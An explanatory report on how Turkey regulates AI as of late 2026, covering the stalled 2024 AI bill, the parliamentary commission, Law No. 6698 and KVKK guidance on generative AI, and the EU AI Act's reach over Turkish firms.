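# AI regulation in Turkey: the 2024 bill, the parliamentary commission, data-protection guidance and the EU AI Act

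## Who makes AI rules in Ankara, and what law applies now

As of early December 2026, Turkey has no general artificial intelligence (AI) law and regulates AI through laws that its parliament wrote for other purposes. A company that sells a chatbot in Istanbul, or a bank that uses software to score loan applicants, is subject to the data-protection statute, the criminal code, consumer law and whichever regulator supervises its industry. There are also official guidance, strategies and unpassed bills on AI, and politicians in Ankara disagree about what should come next.

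*AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*, a country guide by the international law firm CMS, finds no dedicated AI law in force. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a Turkish chapter by the Istanbul firm Yazıcıoğlu Legal, found the same as of April 2026. The evidence for the months since then is indirect. On 15 September Fatih Dönmez, the governing AK Party member who chairs parliament's inquiry into AI, said that Turkey had to build the legal and governance infrastructure of the AI age, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*. On 1 December the industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, promised a digital future with clearly defined responsibilities, as Anka Haber's *Bakan Kacır* (2026) reported. Both men spoke of legal rules as work still to be done, which suggests that no such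 law had passed, and no report of a vote on a general AI law has surfaced.

There are three camps on how Turkey should regulate AI. One wants a single law modelled on the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which sets duties according to a system's risk. Another would apply Turkey's existing laws, above all the data-protection law, and amend them where they leave gaps on AI. A third wants to build national capacity first (computing power, data and trained people), and then pass a Turkish framework law and create a new agency.

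The government has not kept strictly to any one of these. Its Mid-Term Programme for 2026–2028 includes a plan to harmonise Turkish legislation with the EU AI Act by the third quarter of 2026, Chambers notes, but that quarter ended without a general AI law. In October the Speaker of parliament, Numan Kurtulmuş, told an assembly of Turkic parliaments that it would be useful to consider a common model AI law for the Turkic world, according to Haberler's *Kurtulmuş TÜRKPA'da Türk dünyası için yapay zeka model kanununu faydalı buldu* (2026).

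### How a bill becomes law

Only the Grand National Assembly (TBMM), Turkey's single-chamber parliament, can pass a statute. Under constitutional changes that voters approved in 2017, only its members can propose one, except for the annual budget, which the president submits. Ministers therefore cannot introduce an AI bill themselves. When the government wants a law, members of the governing party propose it.

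According to CMS, a bill goes through three stages in parliament. A member introduces it, the relevant committees examine it and may consult experts and affected groups, and the full chamber debates it and votes. The president then has fifteen days to publish the law or send it back for another vote.

How quickly a bill passes depends mostly on whether the majority wants it. In July 2026 the Plan and Budget Committee accepted a bill to raise the lowest pension, as Anadolu Ajansı's *En düşük emekli aylığının artırılmasına yönelik düzenlemeyi de içeren kanun teklifi komisyonda* reported on the 14th. Ten days later the full chamber had made it law, according to the agency's *En düşük emekli aylığının artırılmasına yönelik düzenlemeyi de içeren kanun teklifi TBMM*. By then Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal No. 2/2234 (the 2024 bill), the first attempt at a general AI law, had been before parliament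 for two years. CMS attributes the delay mainly to the sponsoring party's small number of seats.

If a committee has not acted on a bill after 45 days, the Assembly's Rules of Procedure let the bill's sponsors ask the full chamber to take it up directly. The chamber votes on that request, so the majority can refuse it. A bill that the Assembly has not settled by the end of its term lapses, and a member of the next parliament must submit it again. Most bills without majority backing lapse this way. The next general election is due by 2028.

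### What inquiries, decrees and plans can do

A research commission is a temporary committee that gathers information on a subject and writes a report. Its members may question public bodies and invite experts. The full chamber can debate the report, but the debate creates no legal duties. The research commission on AI began work under Dönmez in January 2025. Its February 2026 report recommended a Turkey-specific AI law and a dedicated authority, according to Chambers. The report itself changed nothing for companies using AI, because a member of parliament would still have to turn the recommendation into a bill and a majority would have to pass it.

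Article 104 of the Constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters of executive power without a parliamentary vote. A decree may not regulate basic personal rights or matters that a statute already covers explicitly, and where a decree and a statute conflict, the statute prevails. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that Article 20 of the Constitution makes data protection an individual right and leaves its principles and procedures to statute. The president therefore cannot rewrite data-protection rules for AI by decree.

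The president can reorganise the state by decree. In December 2025, Presidential Decree No. 191 set up a General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence inside the industry ministry, responsible for policy, ethics and coordinating legislation. Decree No. 192 created a second directorate, under the Cybersecurity Presidency, to oversee the security and compliance of AI in the public sector. A decree could also create a new AI agency, since Article 123 of the Constitution allows public bodies to be established that way, but only a statute could give the agency power to fine private companies.

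Strategies and plans carry less legal weight. Turkey's first National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, for 2021–2025, took effect through a presidential circular, which instructs the administration and places no duties on private firms. The OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025) entry describes it as a set of measures for those years and a governance mechanism to carry them out. Its priorities included expertise and jobs, research, access to data and infrastructure, and adapting regulation. A follow-up plan for 2024–2025 added ideas closer to regulation, such as "trusted AI" certificates and specialised inspection teams, but CMS considers both the strategy and its plans non-binding soft law.

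The successor is the government's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for 2026–2030 (the action plan). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced it on 13 June 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches AI Action Plan with $10B investment pledge* (2026). It entered into force on 18 August through another circular, No. 2026/9, according to Moroğlu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. The circular can assign work to ministries, but it cannot replace the AI law that Turkey still lacks.

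### What Law No. 6698 requires

Law No. 6698, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2016, is the statute in force that bears most directly on AI. Its first article sets out duties "binding upon natural or legal persons" who process personal data (Kaya, *Turkish Data Protection Law numbered 6698 (English Translation)*). Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. The Personal Data Protection Authority (KVKK) enforces them. Turkish lawyers often call the statute KVKK too.

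An online shop that puts a foreign company's chatbot on its website needs a legal basis for handling what customers type. That basis can be explicit consent, but the law also accepts others, including the performance of a contract, a legal obligation, and a legitimate interest that does not harm the customer's basic rights. The shop must also keep the data secure and give customers notice of who is processing their data, for what purpose, and who else will receive it. According to Chambers, the maximum fines for 2026 are about 17.1 million lira for security failures and 1.7 million lira for failing to give notice.

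If the chatbot's servers stand outside Turkey, the rules on transfers abroad apply too. Parliament rewrote these in March 2024 through Law No. 7499, as Başyurt (2024) recounts. A transfer now rests on one of three grounds:

- a decision that the destination protects data adequately;
- an approved safeguard, such as a standard contract between sender and recipient;
- failing both, an exception for occasional transfers.

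Explicit consent, once a common route, can now be used only under the exception. When Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* went to press, KVKK had approved written undertakings from only ten controllers and no binding corporate rules, the internal codes that multinational groups use to transfer data among their own companies. In practice, that left the standard contract, whose text KVKK supplies. The parties must notify KVKK within five business days of signing it.

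The same amendments changed the rules for sensitive data, which includes data on health, religion, ethnic origin and biometrics. The law previously relied heavily on explicit consent, especially for health data. The new text keeps a general ban on processing sensitive data but adds exceptions, for example where an employer must process it to meet duties under employment or social-security law. Koksal's *Personal Data Protection Law (KVKK, 6698)*, a Turkish law firm's summary, describes the new transfer regime as a move towards the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR. Controllers still rely on consent more than any other legal ground for AI tools that process biometric data, such as face recognition, according to Chambers.

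Article 11 might count as an AI rule, although it doesn't mention AI. It gives people the right to object when the analysis of their data "solely through automated systems" produces a result against them, in the wording of Prighter's *Article 11*. For example, a loan applicant can object if a scoring program rejects them. But the right covers only adverse results, and a bank could argue that the decision wasn't "solely" automated because an employee looked at the score before refusing the loan. People can also object only after the decision, so the bank is still allowed to let the program make it.

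Baker McKenzie, another international law firm, calls the right to object a qualified right, because the statute restricts it in fields such as budget, tax and financial matters. The Turkish state already uses AI in tax inspections, so a taxpayer flagged by a program may not be able to object.

KVKK has also published guidance on AI, from general recommendations in September 2021 to a guide on generative AI in November 2025. This guidance is not binding, so KVKK cannot fine a company for departing from it, though it can for breaching Law No. 6698. But the guidance shows how KVKK interprets the law, and a company that ignores it takes a risk.

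The statute applies only where a system processes personal data, and guidance cannot change that. Software that steers a factory robot or predicts when a turbine will fail may well fall outside it. The statute also does not require developers to show that an AI system is accurate or safe before selling it. Product-safety and sector rules partly cover this, but Turkey has no formal procedure for checking high-risk AI before it goes on sale.

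### The EU AI Act

The European Union does have such a procedure in its AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, which can seriously affect safety or rights, include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, scores borrowers or helps to examine visa claims. Their providers must manage risks, use good data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. The next level down requires disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Most AI, including spam filters, carries no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

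Turkey is not a member of the EU, but the EU AI Act can apply to Turkish firms. Article 2, in the text that ETO hosts, covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". An Ankara company that ranks job applicants for a German employer would be covered even if its software ran only in Ankara. According to the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, a European firm could otherwise escape the Act by contracting the work to a firm outside the EU. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower than the article's wording. The difference may matter to a Turkish firm whose client passes results into the EU without telling it.

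The EU AI Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the rest, including the transparency duties, on 2 August 2026. The main high-risk duties were due to start that day too, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products, such as toys or lifts, until 2 August 2028. Cooley, a law firm, attributes the delay to missing technical standards, without which companies could not tell how to prove that they complied. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

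### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

- **20 August 2021:** A presidential circular puts the 2021–2025 national AI strategy into effect.
- **September 2021:** KVKK publishes its first recommendations on AI.
- **12 March 2024:** The Official Gazette publishes the amendments to Law No. 6698.
- **24 June 2024:** The 2024 bill reaches parliament.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** The research commission begins work.
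- **November 2025:** KVKK issues its guide on generative AI.
- **December 2025:** Presidential decrees create two AI directorates.
- **February 2026:** The research commission recommends an AI law and a dedicated authority.
- **13 June 2026:** Erdoğan announces the action plan.
- **27 July 2026:** The EU postpones its high-risk rules.
- **18 August 2026:** The action plan enters into force.
- **20 October 2026:** Kurtulmuş backs considering a model AI law for the Turkic world.
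- **7 November 2026:** Kacır sets out the action plan's targets at the TRT World Forum, as Haberler's *Sanayi Bakanı Kacır, yapay zeka planında 5 milyon vatandaşa eğitim vermeyi hedefledi* (2026) reported.

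## The case for one AI law on the EU model: the 2024 bill

The 2024 bill would put AI in Turkey under a single law. It takes much of its vocabulary from the EU AI Act, along with the idea of high-risk systems and the size of the fines. But the bill has only eight articles, about 500 words in English, while the EU Act had 113 articles and 13 annexes when it was adopted. Turkish lawyers have mostly welcomed the attempt but criticised the text.

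### Sponsor, reasons and status

A member of parliament submitted the bill on 24 June 2024. Neither Mondaq's *Law Proposal on Artificial Intelligence*, an annotated translation, nor the law firms' notes on the bill give the member's name or party. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, calls the bill a government proposal, which must be a mistake, since ministers cannot introduce bills.

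In an explanatory note, the sponsor claims that AI is "creating revolutionary changes in critical areas such as health, education, security and transportation" (quoted in Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues, *Turkiye's Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal*, 2024). The sponsor argues that people could misuse AI in ways that violate personal rights and freedoms, and that Turkey needs a legal framework to prevent this. The remedy is monitoring backed by deterrent penalties, according to Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law on Regulations Regarding Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq's *A Landmark Date for Turkish AI Law* describes the sponsor's economic aim as a competitive and innovative environment in line with international standards.

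The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as "under deliberation" and records no committee report, vote or other event after the day of submission. A March 2026 update to Werner's *Turkey Introduces Comprehensive AI Regulation Bill Aligned with EU Standards* (2024) still describes it as a draft. Most bills do not become law. In the legislative year of its submission, members proposed 796 bills and parliament enacted 70, according to Daily Sabah's *Parliament closes second legislative year, enacts 70 bills*.

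### The eight articles

Under Article 1, the bill's purpose is to ensure that AI is used safely, ethically and fairly, and to protect personal data and privacy. The law would apply to everyone who develops, imports, sells or uses AI systems, and to "persons affected by such systems". But none of the later articles gives those affected a way to complain, ask for an explanation or claim compensation.

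Article 2 defines AI as "computer-based systems capable of performing human-like cognitive functions", such as learning and reasoning. The EU definition relies instead on a system's autonomy and its ability to infer, from the data it receives, how to produce predictions or decisions. Engin, Esendal and Çakmakcı (2024), in *The First Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal in Türkiye Has Been Submitted*, point out that the bill leaves out both features. This could matter in court, where a bank might argue that a program that finds patterns in repayment records does nothing "human-like", but would struggle to deny that the program makes inferences from those records.

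The same article defines the businesses and people it calls AI operators. A provider develops, produces and markets AI, an importer brings it in from abroad, and a distributor markets and sells it. A "deployer/user" either distributes AI commercially or uses it in its own operations, so a reseller seems to fit two definitions. Engin and colleagues add that the definitions do not expressly include public authorities. That would be a large gap, because Turkish tax inspectors already use AI. The definitions also leave unclear whether someone who uses a chatbot at home counts as a user.

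Article 3 sets out five principles:

- **Safety:** AI systems must not harm users.
- **Transparency:** people must get clear information about how a system works.
- **Fairness:** results must be fair and free of discrimination.
- **Accountability:** someone must answer for the results.
- **Privacy:** operators must protect personal data.

Engin and colleagues find no detailed rules for putting the principles in Article 3 into practice. If hiring software rejects more women than men, the employer cannot tell from Article 3 whether that alone breaks the law or whether a good business reason would excuse it. Yet the principles are compulsory, so a regulator might treat unfairness as a breach of obligations and fine the employer.

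Article 4 requires risk assessments whenever anyone develops or uses AI. It has no exception for simple tools, so read literally, it would require a company to assess its spam filter, which the EU AI Act does not. For high-risk systems, operators must also take "special measures", register the system and put it through a conformity assessment. The bill does not define high risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Law including business registration requirement* gives autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and AI in the justice system as examples. These probably come from the explanatory note, since they do not appear in the articles. Gürkaynak and colleagues describe three steps for a risk assessment, which probably also come from the note: identify the hazards, evaluate them, then reduce both the risks and the chance that they occur.

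Under Article 5, operators must comply with the law and "supervisory authorities" must have the powers to check that they do. According to Moroğlu Arseven's summary, these powers include inspecting how companies develop and use AI, carrying out conformity assessments, demanding documents and imposing sanctions. Article 6 sets the fines. Article 7 brings the law into force on the day it is published. Article 8, the usual last line of a Turkish statute, leaves the law's execution to the President and does not appoint a regulator.

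### Comparison with the EU AI Act

| Point | 2024 bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Fines for them, but no list | Nine listed practices, such as social scoring |
| High risk | No definition | Listed products and fields, such as hiring, exams and credit |
| Duties of each actor | Mostly the same general duties for all operators | Separate duties for providers, deployers, importers and distributors |
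| General-purpose models | No rules | Documentation and copyright duties, with more for models that pose systemic risk |
| Regulator | "Supervisory authorities" | National market surveillance authorities and the European AI Office |
| Public authorities | Not expressly covered | Expressly covered |
| Transition | None | Stages from February 2025 to August 2028 |

Werner's headline describes the bill as "comprehensive" and "aligned with EU standards", which is hard to reconcile with this table. CMS is more measured in its note on the draft law. It sees a significant step towards harmonisation, with shared aims and principles, but thinks the definitions need work. Gürkaynak and colleagues consider the similarities between the two texts limited. They are right about the operative rules, because the sponsor borrowed the EU's terms and fines but left out most of the rules on what companies must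 do.

The bill's duties would begin at once, but it sets no deadline for the regulations needed to implement them. A defender could answer that this is a framework law and that ministries would fill in the details. The Constitution lets the president and ministries issue regulations to implement a statute, and CMS expects secondary legislation to define high risk, probably in line with the EU AI Act. Until those regulations were issued, however, a hospital with a diagnostic program could owe a conformity assessment before anyone had decided what the assessment involved or who would carry it out. Parliament was more careful with Law No. 6698, which created KVKK and gave organisations two years to make the data they already held comply.

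### Fines for uses that no article bans

The bill's heaviest fine is for "prohibited artificial intelligence applications", but no article prohibits any. Engin and colleagues think this conflicts with the principle of legality, which requires the law to make clear in advance what conduct it punishes.

Regulations could not easily fix this. Turkey's general statute on administrative fines, the Law on Misdemeanours (No. 5326), lets the administration fill in the details of an offence, but only within a framework whose scope and conditions parliament has set. The bill sets no such framework for banned uses. A ministry that banned emotion recognition in schools would be creating the offence itself, and a company fined for it would have a strong case in court. The bill does not say that "prohibited" means forbidden by another law, though one could read it that way.

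The missing definition of high risk is easier to fix. Parliament would already have set the duties to register and assess, so a regulation could list the systems they apply to. The main categories would still be better placed in the statute, because they determine which companies pay for compliance.

The Law on Misdemeanours provides a fallback for the missing supervisor by letting the head of the relevant public body impose a fine where a statute does not name who may do so. For AI, however, several bodies could claim to be the relevant one. KVKK handles personal data, banking and telecoms have their own regulators, and two AI directorates have existed since December 2025. A bank whose loan software discriminated might face three of these bodies, or find that each left the case to another. Baydemir, who writes on administrative law, notes that it is disputed whether Turkey's existing bodies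 can adequately regulate and supervise AI, and examines the reasons for a new institutional model. Dönmez now wants a separate Turkish AI agency, according to Haberler's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026).

### What the fines would amount to

The bill uses the same amounts as the EU AI Act, but in lira instead of euros. Mondaq calculated that 35 million lira was worth about 997,000 euros in June 2024. By late July 2026, a euro cost 54.78 lira, according to the rates displayed with Turktime's *AB'de yapay zekâ kuralları genişliyor*, which made the same sum worth about 639,000 euros.

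| Violation | Ceiling in the bill | In euros, June 2024 | In euros, July 2026 | Ceiling in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned use | 35 million lira or 7% of turnover | 997,000 | 639,000 | 35 million euros or 7% |
| Breach of obligations | 15 million lira or 3% | 427,000 | 274,000 | 15 million euros or 3% |
| False information | 7.5 million lira or 1.5% | 214,000 | 137,000 | 7.5 million euros or 1% |

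The 1.5% figure in the last row comes from the European Commission's announcement of the political deal in December 2023. The final EU AI Act caps the fine for false information at 1% of turnover, which suggests that the sponsor drew on a summary of the deal rather than the finished law.

The bill would need a maximum fine of about 1.9 billion lira to match the EU's top fixed amount at the July exchange rate. Its fixed amounts are low even by Turkish standards. KVKK can already fine a company up to about 17.1 million lira for poor data security, more than the bill's 15 million for breaching AI obligations. The gap exists partly because the Law on Misdemeanours raises fixed fines every January for inflation. These increases apply only to laws in force, so the bill's figures lose value while it waits in parliament.

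The percentages do not lose value in this way, but the bill links them to the fixed amounts only with the word "or" and does not specify which applies. Under the EU AI Act, the limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. All three of the bill's percentages equal the matching fixed amount at an annual turnover of 500 million lira, so the choice matters more the further a company's turnover is from that figure.

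For a software firm with a turnover of 200 million lira (about 3.7 million euros), 3% of turnover is 6 million lira. If a Turkish supervisor could choose the higher limit, the firm would risk a fine of 15 million lira, or 7.5% of its turnover, for breaching its obligations. Under the EU AI Act, a firm of this size would risk only the 6 million. The bill could therefore treat a small company more harshly than the EU does, even though its amounts are far smaller.

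For a very large company, the problem is what counts as turnover. The EU AI Act specifies worldwide turnover, but the bill refers only to "annual turnover", which might mean sales in Turkey. For a foreign company with sales of 1 billion lira in Turkey and 100 billion worldwide, the top fine would be 70 million lira if only Turkish sales count and 7 billion if worldwide sales do.

### The argument for alignment

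The bill has weaknesses, but a better law on the same model could still be right for Turkey. Official policy points towards one. CMS connects the bill to the 2021–2025 national AI strategy, which aimed to harmonise Turkish rules with international standards, and notes that Turkey often uses EU law as a model. The Mid-Term Programme later named the EU AI Act specifically, though the government missed its deadline of September 2026. Turkey is also a candidate for EU membership, which would require it to adopt EU law in full, but accession talks have been stalled since 2018.

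The customs union between Turkey and the EU strengthens the practical case for this model. Since it took effect at the end of 1995, Turkey has had to align its technical rules for industrial goods with the EU's, so that a Turkish washing machine or lift can be sold in Europe without a second set of tests. The EU AI Act is in large part a product-safety law, and it covers AI inside machinery, lifts and toys. If Turkey's rules for those goods diverge from the EU's, its manufacturers could face new barriers in their largest export market. But the customs union does not cover services, so this reasoning is weaker for software sold on its own.

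Suppose the firm with a turnover of 200 million lira sells CV-ranking software to a supermarket chain in Istanbul and an employer in Munich. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to the Munich version. These include checking the training data for bias and keeping a technical file. The firm can do the conformity assessment for hiring software itself, but it must register the system in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU.

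None of this applies to the version it sells in Istanbul. The main constraint there is Law No. 6698, which has rules on notice and on objecting to automated decisions. The firm could save money by leaving the bias checks out of the Turkish version, and the supermarket's applicants would then have less protection than those in Munich.

If Turkish law closely followed the EU's, the firm could sell one product with one technical file in both countries. Complying at home would cost it little, because it would already have done the work for Munich. A rival that sells only in Turkey would have to do all of that work from the beginning. Exporters would probably welcome such a law, and job applicants might too, but purely domestic firms would bear new costs. The strength of the economic case therefore depends on how many Turkish AI companies sell to the EU.

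The benefit is limited even for the exporter. The EU AI Act will apply to its sales in Munich whatever the Turkish parliament does, and registering with a Turkish authority would not replace any of the European steps. The 2024 bill would also not give the firm the single technical file, because it leaves unclear whether CV ranking is high-risk in Turkey and whether a supervisor would accept the firm's own assessment or insist on carrying out another.

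### Whether an EU-style law would suit Turkey

Copying a better version of the EU's law would raise other difficulties. The EU AI Act relies on technical standards, testing bodies and market inspectors. Turkey has some of these for physical products, thanks to the customs union, but much less for software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. Turkey's rise from 53rd in 2021 to 47th in 2023 in the Government AI Readiness Index (Caglayan Aksoy, 2025) is little evidence that an inspector in Ankara could examine a hiring model for bias, because the index covers such things as human resources, infrastructure and vision.

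Cost is the other common objection. Gürkaynak and colleagues expect the bill to increase expenses and paperwork for the state and business, with some industries affected more than others. They also see possible gains: people may use AI more if they trust it, and common tests for high-risk systems could create fair conditions and attract investment. Those gains depend on tests that the bill does not describe. Gürkaynak and colleagues recommend a broad AI law followed by regulations for each sector, and they want it tied to the existing rules on product safety and liability, which the bill does not address.

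Turkey has already had to catch up with changes to an EU law it used as a model. Parliament based Law No. 6698 on the EU's 1995 data-protection directive and passed it in the spring of 2016, within weeks of the EU's adoption of the GDPR to replace that directive. Turkey did not bring its rules on sensitive data and foreign transfers closer to the GDPR until 2024. The same could happen with AI law. If parliament had copied the EU AI Act with its original dates in 2024, Turkish companies would have come under the main high-risk duties in August 2026, days after the EU had postponed them for its own companies. This is a good reason to make the dates and technical lists easy to change, but a weaker reason to reject the model, since a company that exports to the EU has to follow the changes anyway.

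Dönmez puts the objection in terms of independence. According to TRT Haber's *Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" mesajı*, he said in September that the aim is an AI order with Turkey "at the wheel". The phrase does not identify any EU rule that would be wrong for Turkey. Members of parliament proposed a more concrete alternative in November 2025, a bill that would add rules on AI to existing Turkish statutes, as Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments to Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence* describes.

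## The case for using and amending existing laws: KVKK guidance and narrow bills

The November 2025 bill would amend five statutes, including Law No. 6698, to cover AI. Using and amending existing laws is more the current practice of most Turkish institutions than a declared programme, and someone could support it without opposing a general AI law later.

The main argument for using and amending existing laws is speed. In *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı* (2026), a document on generative AI at work, KVKK describes Law No. 6698 as covering all processing of personal data, whatever the technology. A company that pastes customer records into a chatbot therefore has the same basic duties as one that keeps them in a spreadsheet, and KVKK can explain those duties without waiting for parliament. When KVKK published its guide to generative AI in November 2025, the 2024 bill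 had been in parliament for 17 months.

### KVKK's guidance, 2021 to 2026

KVKK published its first general recommendations on AI in September 2021 and updated them in July 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. For projects that put personal data at high risk, KVKK recommends a privacy impact assessment, in which the developer works out how the system could harm people and whether the processing is lawful. It also recommends that developers use anonymised data if that gives the same result, let people object to processing, and keep humans involved in decisions. It advises designers to avoid purely automated decisions that ignore the views of the person affected, which goes further than Article 11 of the statute, under which people can only object afterwards.

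In February 2025 KVKK advised ordinary users to keep names, addresses, phone numbers and identity details out of AI tools and to use general wording, according to EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025).

The guide of 24 November 2025 is much more detailed. Its 15 questions cover personal data from the collection of training material to the system's answers. A generative AI service usually involves at least two companies, the developer of the model and the business that uses it, and either can be the data controller. *Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection In Türkiye* (Ceyhan, 2026) explains that KVKK looks at who actually decides the purposes and means of processing, whatever the contract says. A developer can be a controller when it trains a model and a processor when it handles data on a customer's instructions. A business that buys access to a closed model may know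 little about the training data, so KVKK also considers how much the business can see and how much control the developer keeps.

However, using another company's tool does not remove a business's responsibility. A business that decides which personal data go into the tool, and why, may well be a controller, as Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guidelines*.

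Each use of the data needs its own legal basis. Temizer (2025), in *Turkish DPA Publishes Guideline On Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection*, distinguishes between processing a user's message to run the model and later using that message to improve the model. A contract with the user might justify using the message to generate a reply but not to train the model. The controller must also state its purpose precisely. KVKK considers "to develop our database" too vague to satisfy the statute.

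Consent is a weak legal basis for training AI models on personal data. Gürkaynak and colleagues report that KVKK doubts people can give free and informed consent to uses that nobody can yet predict, and that a developer may struggle to remove the data from a finished model if the consent turns out to be invalid. Mondaq's *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data* describes consent as a fallback when no other legal ground is available. Most commercial developers therefore probably rely on legitimate interest, which they have to weigh against the rights of people who may never have heard of them.

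Much of the training data comes from the open web, and KVKK does not accept that publication alone makes it lawful to use. Law No. 6698 allows processing data that people have made public themselves, but KVKK reads this as covering only the purpose for which they published it. On that reading, a plumber who posts a phone number to find customers has not agreed to its use in a training set. KVKK also expects privacy notices to disclose web scraping and wants users to know when they are talking to a chatbot. A data controller whose purpose changes must give people a new notice.

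People keep their rights over training data, prompts and outputs. An answer can contain personal data even if the prompt did not, for example when someone asks who runs the pharmacy in a certain village. Temizer adds that KVKK interprets the right to object to automated results as letting people have the grounds of a decision reassessed as well as its outcome. A bank that used AI to refuse a loan would then have to reconsider its reasons, not just run the program again.

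The guide also has specific safeguards for children (Mutlu, 2025, *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data Published*). These matter because Law No. 6698 has no separate rules for children's data.

KVKK released the workplace document on 5 March 2026 (Polat, 2026, *Announcement of the Personal Data Protection Authority*). It covers public tools from other companies, especially "shadow AI", the use of such tools by staff without their employer's knowledge or approval. KVKK thinks a total ban would be unrealistic and might lead staff to hide more of this use. It recommends a clear policy, limits on what staff may type in, access controls, and training. Later that month, it published a paper on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

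### An example: customer complaints in a foreign chatbot

Suppose a company in Ankara sells kitchen appliances online. Its staff paste customers' complaints into a free chatbot with servers abroad to summarise them and draft replies. The complaints contain names, addresses and order numbers, and a few describe burns. The table combines the statute with KVKK's guidance.

| Step | Decide | Document | Forbid |
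|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what staff use | Which tools to approve, and for which jobs | Approved tools, their users and the data they receive | Personal accounts and unapproved tools |
| Choose a legal basis | Why handling complaints requires a chatbot | The purpose, the legal basis and any balancing of interests | Reuse of complaints to train the provider's model |
| Inform customers | Whether the current notice covers the chatbot | The new notice and its date | A request for consent hidden inside the notice |
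| Send data abroad | Which ground for transfer applies | The standard contract and the notification to KVKK | Any pasting of personal data before the contract is signed |
| Prepare the text | Which details the chatbot needs | The method for removing identities | Names, contact details, order numbers and health details |
| Use the answer | Who checks it | Checks and corrections | A refused refund on the chatbot's word alone |

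The rows on legal basis, notice and transfers come directly from Law No. 6698. Those on approved tools and human checks are mostly KVKK's advice, though an employer that ignored it could struggle to prove that it kept the data secure.

Transfers are likely to cause the most trouble. A standard contract needs the chatbot provider's signature, and the provider of a free service has little reason to sign a Turkish contract with a small retailer. The exception for occasional transfers would not help, because it excludes transfers in the ordinary course of business. KVKK's January 2025 guide covers this point, according to EY's *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması*. The company would probably have to buy a business service from a provider willing to sign, or run a model on its own servers in Turkey.

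It could avoid the problem by anonymising each complaint first, since Law No. 6698 does not cover anonymous data. But deleting the name may not be enough, because someone could still identify the customer if the complaint mentions, for example, a kettle delivered to the only dentist in a small town. Ceyhan notes that KVKK expects a controller to be able to demonstrate anonymity by objective, technical criteria, and until it can, the text remains personal data.

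If the provider trains its model on the complaints, it is using them for its own purpose and probably becomes a controller for that purpose. The retailer would then need a separate justification for disclosing its customers' data to another controller. The retailer should switch off training in the tool's settings and prohibit it in the contract. Otherwise, a customer who later asks for deletion may have their data removed from the retailer's files but not from the model.

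To enforce its policy, the company might also want to read what employees type. Their messages can be personal data too, and in September 2026 KVKK's Board issued a decision on how employers may monitor work communication channels. The company would need to follow that decision before checking prompts.

### How far KVKK can enforce its guidance

KVKK cannot fine a company simply for departing from a guide, so the obvious criticism is that companies will follow the inexpensive parts and ignore the rest. But Gürkaynak and colleagues see the generative AI guide as a clear indication of KVKK's enforcement priorities and think companies that ignore it may face more investigations.

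KVKK also has a stronger instrument, the principle decision. Its Board can issue one when it finds that a violation is widespread, and the decision applies to all data controllers in that situation. The maximum fine for breaking one is the same as for poor data security. The September decision on monitoring staff is a principle decision. The legal news listed with Mutlu's note includes others from 2026, on biometric attendance tracking and on keeping consent forms separate from privacy notices. Their titles do not mention AI, but the Board could use principle decisions to make parts of its AI guidance enforceable without a vote in parliament.

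KVKK publishes summaries of only some of its decisions, so it is hard to judge how it punishes misuse of AI in practice. Its best-known fines concern social media. The largest that Chambers knew of in 2025 was 11.5 million lira, imposed on Instagram in 2024 for weak data security. KVKK also penalised Instagram for turning children's private accounts into business accounts without proper age checks or parental consent. It did this without a special law on children, which supports the case for using existing statutes, but the sum was trivial for Instagram's owner, Meta.

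A broader revision of Law No. 6698 could give people more protection. EY's *2025 yılında dijital hukuk alanında yaşanan gelişmeler* reports that the government planned to finish aligning the law with the GDPR in the third quarter of 2026. The GDPR restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects before they are made, so full alignment would close a gap in Article 11 of the Turkish law. The news listed with Mutlu's note, which runs to 30 October, includes no such amendment.

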